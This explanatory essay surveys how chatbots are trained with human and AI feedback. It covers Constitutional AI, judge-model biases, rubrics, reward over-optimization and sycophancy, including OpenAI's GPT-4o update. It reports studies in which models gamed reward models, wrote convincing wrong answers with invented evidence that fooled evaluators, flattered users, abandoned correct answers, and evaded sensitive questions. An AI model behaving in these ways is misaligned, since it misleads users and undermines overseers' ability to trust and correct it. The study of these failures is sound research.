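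Length is harder to correct for. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that the length of the comments contains some, but not all, of the information about which one Reddit users preferred. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' reward models picked the answer with more votes in 82% of the pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% of the pairs where it was shorter. With more training, accuracy rose steadily on the pairs where the shorter answer had more votes and stayed about the same on the others, so a large enough set of votes taught the models to rely less on length.

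More votes also made the models better at spotting factual errors and replies that were irrelevant or incomplete. The largest model improved on mathematics, code and factual questions too. But more votes did not help any of the models predict subjective preferences, whether these came from chatbot users, trained annotators or GPT-4. The researchers suspect style was the reason, because their models had come to favour concise answers and some of these judges preferred longer ones. Votes seem to teach a model much more about what is wrong with a reply than about which of two acceptable replies a particular person would prefer.

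The choice of website also matters. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites, the Stack Exchange model predicted chatbot users' choices 62.8% of the time, the Quora model 60.2% and the Reddit model 55.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 62.9%, so it had learned something from the votes that applied beyond mathematics. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tried the Stanford dataset, which comes from Reddit, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). After correcting for length, they found no meaningful improvement over a model trained on demonstrations.

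### Judging by written principles

A language model can also compare replies without any votes. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) used this method at Anthropic to make a chatbot less harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them. Training on a model's judgements is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

In the first stage, a model criticizes and rewrites its own replies. The researchers started with a chatbot they had trained on human comparisons for helpfulness but not for harmlessness. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. A program then gave the chatbot a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its reply, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy. The program next told it to rewrite the reply without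 the harmful content, and it advised against hacking. The program repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten replies, mixed with the original chatbot's answers to ordinary requests.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were generally less harmful. For large models, asking for a rewrite without criticism worked nearly as well. The researchers kept the criticism partly because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

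The second stage replaced the raters with a judge model. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each prompt, and the program presented them to the judge as options A and B of a multiple-choice question. The question included one of the principles, such as choosing the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label. If the judge gave A 80%, the reward model learned to predict an 80% chance of A winning, which corresponds to scoring A 1.39 higher than B. The rest of the training was the same as in RLHF.

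In the basic version, the judge was a base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, so it had never trained on human rankings. In another version, the helpful chatbot judged the replies and reasoned step by step before choosing, which made its choices too confident. A probability of 99% corresponds to a score lead of 4.6, and chatbots trained on such labels gave extreme replies. The replies improved when the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which reduces the largest lead to 0.41.

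Crowdworkers found the resulting chatbots less harmful than an older one trained on human comparisons for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The older chatbot often avoided sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that", whereas the new ones nearly always explained their objections. But the comparison favours the new method. The crowdworkers who produced the older chatbot's training data had simply chosen the less harmful reply, which rewarded evasion. For the final test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, and they acknowledge that the earlier crowdworkers had not received this instruction.

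With too much training, the chatbots became overly harsh or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. Training can evidently over-optimize a chatbot against a model judge, just as it can against a reward model trained on human rankings.

### Which human labels remained

Bai and colleagues replaced only the human labels for harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 comparisons by the judge and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so people still supplied more than 40% of the comparisons. People also wrote the judge's worked examples and 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The chatbot that wrote the first replies had already been trained with RLHF.

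A few pages of principles and examples still replaced tens of thousands of human judgements about harmlessness, because the model acting as judge had already learned in pretraining what people consider harmful. The researchers also tested models on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, about half of which they had written to be harder than an earlier set. Large models that reasoned step by step were approaching the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

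### Human and AI feedback side by side

Lee and colleagues tested whether AI feedback can replace human feedback on helpfulness, which *Constitutional AI* had not done. They trained two versions of a small Google model, one on comparisons labelled by people and the other on comparisons labelled by PaLM 2. PaLM 2 was a larger model that Google had trained to follow instructions, but not with reinforcement learning. People then judged the results.

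| | SFT model | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the SFT model's | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the SFT model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

When people compared a model trained on AI feedback with one trained on human feedback, they preferred the AI-feedback model 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither had a clear advantage. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds of label gave no improvement over human labels alone.

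The judge didn't need to be larger than the model in training. When an instruction-following version of the same small model labelled the summaries, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Yet 68% of the time, people preferred summaries from the model trained with those labels to the SFT model's. A reward model can average out much of the noise in such labels, as it does with human ones.

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model. They asked the judge to rate each new reply from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge put half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the reply scored 7.5. In the dialogue test, the judge was an exact copy of the model before training, and people preferred the trained model to the SFT model 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve by judging its own replies, which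 fits Swamy and colleagues' explanation that judging is easier than writing.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI feedback at equal cost. They put the cost of a human comparison at $1.30 and that of an AI-labelled one at about one cent, including generating the conversation. For $400, a developer could buy 307 human comparisons of helpful replies or about 39,000 AI ones. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind, using SFT and then DPO.

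The AI data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars, then the models stopped improving or got slightly worse. Human data did little until the budget reached $13,000, when it overtook the AI data on helpfulness for two of the three models. It never overtook the AI data on summaries. Splitting the budget between the two sources didn't help. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, won at most 72% of summary comparisons after training on AI data and 59% after training on human data, but only 52 to 56% after training on a mixture.

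These results are weaker evidence about judges than those from Lee and colleagues. A language model picked the winning replies, and it may favour the same kinds of replies as the model that labelled the training data. The two kinds of data also differed in their replies, not just their labels, so better replies could explain some of the advantage. But AI labels cost so much less that developers have a strong reason to use them even if they are somewhat worse.

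### How often judges agree with people

How often a model agrees with people means little unless we also know how often people agree with each other. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends reading the two figures together, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't report in their methods how often people agree.

| | Two people | Model and person |
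|---|---|---|
| Summaries (Lee and colleagues) | 73–77% | 78% |
| Summaries (Banerjee and colleagues) | 60% | 66% and 78% |
| Helpful replies (Banerjee and colleagues) | 80% | 72% and 76% |

The models seem to agree with a person about as often as a second person does, and InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other at a similar rate (72.6%). However, Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs of summaries that the human annotator had felt confident about. Those pairs were probably easier, so 78% may overstate how often the judge agrees with people. On dialogue, their best judges agreed with people 69% of the time about helpfulness and 72% about harmlessness. Banerjee and colleagues used only 50 comparisons per task, so the margin of error is about 12 points, and the two people had also written the paper.

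A model that agrees with human raters as often as another person does isn't necessarily as good a judge, because the two may make different kinds of mistakes. *PromptOps* lists three biases that earlier studies found in model judges: the order of the replies affects the choice, long or fluent replies get too much credit, and judges favour text from their own family of models. Using a more capable judge doesn't by itself remove these biases.

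Bias from the order of the replies is the easiest to correct. Lee and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If the judge gives the salt reply 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label becomes 60%. Length bias is harder to correct because it differs between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of the models it tested preferred longer replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. Judges also differed in which model families they preferred, and didn't always favour their own.

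Asking the same judge again doesn't correct a bias like this. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes on each pair from one model, and on average about nine in ten agreed with the majority. But if the judge favors long replies, that bias affects all 32 votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers a reply with a model's estimate of it, so the chatbot learns any bias in the estimate. Some researchers now combine many AI labels with a few careful human ones to correct for this.

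### Comparing a reply with a person's answer

Goldberg proposed giving the judge an easier task. A person writes an answer to each question, as for a demonstration, but instead of training on that wording, the chatbot writes its own answer, and a second model, the judge, compares the two. The judge might check whether they mean the same thing, or whether the chatbot's answer contains facts that the person's doesn't. It could also turn one answer into a list of questions and look for the answers in the other.

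The person's answer supplies the title of the film about Han Solo, so the judge only has to compare two texts, which Goldberg considers language models good at. The reward still applies to the chatbot's own answer, so a developer can give a wrong title a lower score than "I don't know". Developers can also use one human answer to score any number of attempts, which is much cheaper than having a person read each one.

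Developers now use language models to do a version of the raters' job. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes training a research agent with rewards from Gemini Flash Lite, an inexpensive model that compares each answer with a known correct one. To test this judge, the researchers compared it with a larger Gemini model on 1,176 answers, and the two agreed on 97.6% of them. In the 28 cases where they disagreed, the inexpensive model was wrong 15 times and the larger one 13 times. Agreement between two related models wouldn't reveal errors that both made, but it suggests that a judge given the correct answer doesn't need to be very powerful.

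The method suits questions with one right answer much better than open-ended requests. If the person's answer to the carpet question recommends salt and the chatbot's recommends soda water, a comparison would find a difference in meaning, even though both are decent advice. A judge told to accept other good advice would again need its own knowledge of carpets.

### Rewards that need no opinion

For some tasks, a program can check the result without a judge. Lambert gives two examples in *The Rise of Reasoning Models*. When a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. When the model is asked to write code for the Fibonacci sequence, the program runs the code and checks that the tenth number is 55. Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In January 2025, the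 Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a base model to reason at length with large-scale reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on demonstrations.

These rewards cover only what the program checks. Lambert mentions that reasoning models used to switch into Chinese or French partway through their reasoning. A correct final answer earned the full reward either way, so developers had to add a separate reward for staying in one language. They also added rewards for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, which, like the language, is simple enough for a program to check.

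Tone and tact are hard to check with a program. If a user says they have already scrubbed a wool carpet with bleach, being tactful means telling them the damage may be permanent without making them feel foolish. A program could count apologies or search for rude words, but it might pass a cold reply or fail a kind one.

It is just as hard to check whether a chatbot asks questions at the right time. Askell and colleagues say a helpful assistant should ask relevant follow-up questions. A program can easily detect a question mark, but if it rewarded every question, the chatbot would soon ask one in every reply. "What is the carpet made of?" is useful only if the user hasn't already said and the answer would change the advice.

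Their experiments also suggest why judgements of better and worse matter most for this part of conversation. On tasks with a pass or fail result, such as writing code that works, training a model to tell good results from bad brought little advantage over training it to imitate good ones. On tasks with many degrees of quality, such as writing summaries, learning from comparisons worked much better than imitation. Conversation is more like the second kind of task, because most replies are better or worse by degrees.

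### Scoring guides

A model can also apply a written scoring guide, or rubric, item by item, which is a middle ground between a program's check and a general opinion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook behind Lambert's course, presents rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers can't be verified.

A guide for the carpet question might give one point for clear steps in the right order, one for a warning about wool, and one for asking about the material if the user hasn't named it. It might deduct three points for recommending bleach. A reply with clear steps, the warning and the bleach would score −1, while a reply with only the steps would score 1. A human ranking would put the replies in the same order but wouldn't show that the bleach was the reason.

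Scoring with these items still requires judgement. A model has to decide whether the steps are clear, and its usual biases may affect that decision. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the guide and why the penalty for bleach should be three points instead of one. If the guide left out tact, the chatbot would not be rewarded for tact.

Lambert says that developers now mix rewards for checked answers with subjective scores, and that the clean division between the two is mostly useful for teaching the subject. For a single reply, a program might score whether the code is correct and a model might score how clear the explanation is.

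### What is known about ChatGPT

OpenAI's 2022 account of the rankings used to train ChatGPT covers the original chatbot and doesn't establish how OpenAI trains ChatGPT's current models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that methods for making general-purpose models helpful and harmless still rely mainly on human feedback. It also discusses using AI to help people evaluate difficult answers, and notes that the extent to which developers train the most advanced models this way "is not publicly known". Lambert's account suggests that ChatGPT's training probably mixes human ratings, model judges, scoring guides and checks, but it doesn't give the proportions, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of ChatGPT's present manner comes from raters. OpenAI has also used ratings that users click, which have their own problems.

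### Whose standards does the judge apply?

Bai and colleagues used a base model to judge replies, which is the clearest case of a text-trained model doing the raters' job. The model had learned from existing text that hacking is illegal and that some remarks are cruel. But people chose the principles, wrote the worked examples and decided that explaining a refusal was better than evading the question. Other judges involve more human input. Lee and colleagues used a model that had been trained to follow instructions, and a developer who uses a finished chatbot as a judge also brings in whatever preferences its raters had.

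Written principles make these choices easier to see and to change. When Anthropic's chatbots became too harsh, the researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help. With human feedback, they would have needed new instructions for the raters and new comparisons. But written principles also leave the decision to a few people. Bai and colleagues say they chose theirs in a fairly ad hoc way, and they think a larger group should develop such principles in future. They also argue that a developer can't avoid choosing principles, since a system without written ones still follows hidden or implicit ones.

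The principle about a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person contains very little information. It works because the judge learned in pretraining how people use those words and how such a person might answer. The same judge could just as easily apply a principle favoring the rudest reply, and its training on text doesn't determine which principle to use.

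## What do human ratings teach that nobody intended?

Raters decide which standard a chatbot learns, but a ranking records only which reply they preferred, not why. If most raters favor a trait that the developer never meant to reward, the reward model learns to score it highly, and some of ChatGPT's best-known faults began this way.

### Longer answers

In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT was often too wordy and overused certain phrases, such as reminders that it was a language model. The company attributed these problems to over-optimization and to its trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

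A longer answer is often the better one. The one-word reply "Salt" is worse advice about the carpet than a reply that gives the steps and warns about wool, so a reward model rightly learns that length tends to go with quality. The harm comes when raters also favor the longer of two equally helpful replies. If they choose it 55% of the time, the reward model scores it 0.20 higher, because σ(0.20) is 0.55. InstructGPT's KL penalty was so small that reinforcement learning could turn even this small difference into a strong preference for length.

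Training a model on readers' votes can make its replies longer and lower their quality. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes this result in an experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who based a model's rewards on Stack Exchange votes.

Schulman worried more about consistent biases than about noise. He told Talk RL that a developer can instruct raters to reward brevity, but this may not be enough. OpenAI had already told the people evaluating InstructGPT that a helpful reply doesn't ramble, and ChatGPT, which it trained by the same methods, was still wordy.

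A developer could also correct the scores. If length alone added 0.20 to the longer reply's score, subtracting 0.20 would remove the advantage. But that number is hard to estimate. The warning about wool makes a reply both longer and better, so a correction that treated the whole effect of length as bias would penalize the warning too.

### Pushing the score too far

Over-optimization is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of human raters, because measuring over-optimization with people would take a huge number of comparisons.

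The researchers took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as their "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's replies with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score kept rising.

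The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the gold score, R, which starts at zero:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α describes how quickly the replies improve at first, and β describes how quickly the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.

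For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can work out d for any number of replies. The table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Replies to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. In this example, choosing the reply the proxy scores highest out of 24 million would be no better than taking one at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000.

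For reinforcement learning, the formula peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning has to move the policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, both to improve it and to over-optimize it. But for the same rise in the proxy's score, the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

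A larger reward model lowers β, so the peak is higher and comes later. In the formula for reinforcement learning, if α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak from 1.36 to 1.79. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger policy gained less from the training because its replies were better to begin with, but it didn't over-optimize more than a smaller one.

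### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality of a reply plus some unrelated noise, both normally distributed. Choosing replies with high scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise:

real share of each extra point = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If quality has three times the variance of the noise, each extra point on the proxy score corresponds to 0.75 points of real quality on average. Quality therefore rises with the score, but by less than the score does.

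Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because optimization produces replies unlike those the reward model trained on. If the longer reply was always the better one in its training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer replies, well beyond any length the raters saw. The researchers had observed this in other experiments with InstructGPT's setup, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. This connects OpenAI's two explanations for ChatGPT's wordiness, because over-optimization can exaggerate a preference that was reasonable for the replies raters compared.

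The KL penalty didn't help much in this experiment. It worked like stopping training early, and it didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the policy's new replies should work better, because, as Schulman told Talk RL, the policy has by then exploited some of the old model's flaws. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing the distance d into k equal rounds:

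R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term, βd log k, is the gain from the extra rounds. At the peak of a single round, the gold score equals βd, so three rounds covering the same total distance would multiply it by 1 + log 3, or about 2.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers didn't test.

Researchers are still refining these curves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000.

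The experiment deliberately excludes rater error, since the gold model's labels are correct by definition. A human rater may choose a reply that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to be grasping a ball. A larger reward model would learn to predict such rating mistakes more accurately.

### Convincing without being correct

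Wen and colleagues looked for this kind of error in language models, using tasks with known answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. They also trained DeepSeek-Coder, a model of the same size, to write programs. Both models learned first from demonstrations and then from rewards, with PPO.

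For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated a human reviewer. People in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

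The researchers then hired people to judge answers the model gave before and after reinforcement learning. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a reading question and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, rewards from judged arguments | Reading, rewards from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in evaluators' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
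| Wrong answers they accepted, before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The answers were barely more correct than before, but evaluators approved more of them because the wrong ones had become more convincing. Before reinforcement learning, the model might start by defending answer A and end up defending B. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more believable. The programs it wrote became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. One faulty program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

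Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct answers. These models gave more correct answers, and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

The time limits matter a great deal because nobody could check an argument against a whole passage in three minutes. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people roughly 15 minutes to read. By contrast, reinforcement learning greatly increased InstructGPT's share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA. Rewards from human judgment can make answers more accurate when raters can recognize the truth, but otherwise they favor answers that look true.

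One remedy is to make answers easier to check. Schulman told Talk RL that WebGPT's raters often knew little about the topics they judged and would have struggled without citations, which let them see whether a source supported a claim. But in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the model sometimes supported a wrong answer with real but selective quotations from the passage. A citation helps raters catch this only if they read the text around the quotation. Researchers have also proposed having other models help raters by criticizing answers or writing tests. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tried such help on errors designed, or trained, to be missed.

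### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. If a user attributed a poem by John Donne to Sylvia Plath, an assistant might discuss it as Plath's, although it could name the real author when asked. In one example, GPT-4 correctly answered that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. When the user doubted the answer, GPT-4 apologized and changed it to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

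Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants, so Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in Anthropic's comparisons of helpfulness. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

probability that a person prefers reply A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

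Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if it has less, and 0 if both replies have the same amount. Each α is the feature's weight. With 23 weights, this formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was small, since no feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Other things being equal, people also preferred truthful replies, so the ratings rewarded both truthfulness and agreement. The two conflict only when the user is wrong.

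To test that case, the researchers collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that corrected the user with replies that persuasively agreed. The reward model for Claude 2 scored agreement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This exaggerates the problem, because the corrections gave no details and the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than agreement. For the hardest misconceptions, though, agreement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access and didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, also usually preferred the truthful explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

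Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation in the reward model's input. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic replies, without any new ratings.

### Does sycophancy come from the ratings?

Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through each stage of training. In three tests, they challenged the models' correct answers, checked whether the models adopted a user's stated opinions, and asked for personal advice to measure how far the models protected the user's self-image. The table shows the results averaged across the three models.

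| Sycophancy score | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up correct answers | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Adopting the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protecting the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase came with the demonstrations. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. The base models were already quite sycophantic on the first two tests, which is unsurprising, because a person's stated opinion is a good clue to what comes next in ordinary writing.

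These results weaken the claim that ratings are the main source of sycophancy, but the ratings used for ChatGPT could still have contributed to it. The three models were trained on preferences with DPO or a related method, not with PPO and a separate reward model. Developers also often use existing chatbots to write demonstrations. If raters' preferences had made those chatbots agreeable, the new model could learn the habit in SFT, before anyone collected rankings for it. The scores by stage can't distinguish this from a habit the model would have learned from human-written demonstrations anyway.

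Agreement is also often right, as when a user says that bleach ruins wool. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human comparisons. They subtracted how often people preferred the less agreeable reply from how often people preferred the more agreeable one.

| | Anthropic's comparisons | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
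|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers | Users of the site | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Sharma and colleagues found a preference for agreement in ratings from Anthropic's crowdworkers, but part of it was probably justified, because the crowdworkers mostly rewarded agreement when the user was right. A reward model may still learn the simpler rule that agreement scores well and apply it when the user is wrong.

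Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scoring guides that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than copies trained with guides that played those values down. The researchers chose these values because they were likely to cause this, and values chosen at random moved the results in both directions.

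### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

By then OpenAI was combining several rewards, which measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules for its models, and whether users liked it. The update added a reward based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

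Suppose a user is proud of a plan to clean a wool carpet with bleach. An honest reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on the reward from user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The flattering reply scores higher once user ratings have more than about 46% of the weight. Neither reward has changed, and each may work well on its own. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights. It said the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and that each change had looked beneficial separately. It described its account of the causes as an early assessment.

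A trainer ranks replies to a conversation as part of a job, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up may be judging a comment on their own marriage or business plan. Users also usually click before trying the advice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first report on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this difference in roles, because real users favored agreement with invalid moral and personal claims far more than Anthropic's crowdworkers did. However, the two groups compared different replies, so their roles may not explain the whole gap.

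The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behavior, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials count thumbs-up clicks, among other things, so OpenAI was partly judging the update by the same signal it had added to the training. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

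By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. The change reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let behavior problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let some users try new versions early. It didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Most of these remedies help catch a bad model, and only the change in how OpenAI weighs feedback would make training less likely to produce one.

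### Whose preferences?

The users who click the feedback buttons are a different group from the contractors OpenAI hired. InstructGPT learned the preferences of a few dozen screened contractors. Other contractors liked its replies about as much, but they were doing the same paid work, so their agreement is weak evidence of what people in general prefer.

A different group of raters might change what a model learns. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred replies that didn't support invalid moral or personal claims, while Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred replies that did, so a developer who trained on one collection would reward behavior that the other discourages. Nationality may not explain the difference, since the Community Alignment project set out to study diverse values, and its annotators may have judged more carefully than people casually trying out chatbots. What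 a reward model learns depends on the instructions and setting as well as the raters.

Optimization can also override the preferences of a large minority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a blunt reply and 40% a gentle one, and the SFT model writes each half the time. The reward model would score the blunt reply 0.41 higher. With a KL penalty of β = 1, the ideal policy would be blunt 60% of the time, matching the raters. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, it would practically always be blunt. More raters from more countries would make the 60% a better estimate, but the chatbot would still almost never give the reply the other 40% prefer.

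OpenAI recognized this difficulty after the GPT-4o update, writing that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week. It said it would let users choose among several personalities and was looking for ways to include "broader, democratic feedback" in the default.

Adapting to each user brings back the earlier problem of inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a description of the user just before a question, such agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect in their study. It also rose when the models received an earlier conversation with someone else, so they weren't only adjusting to the views of the person asking. Long analytical text with no personal content slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. Knowing that a user has a wool carpet should improve the chatbot's advice. But if the same profile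 also reveals that the user is proud of their cleaning methods, the chatbot might be less likely to object to the bleach.
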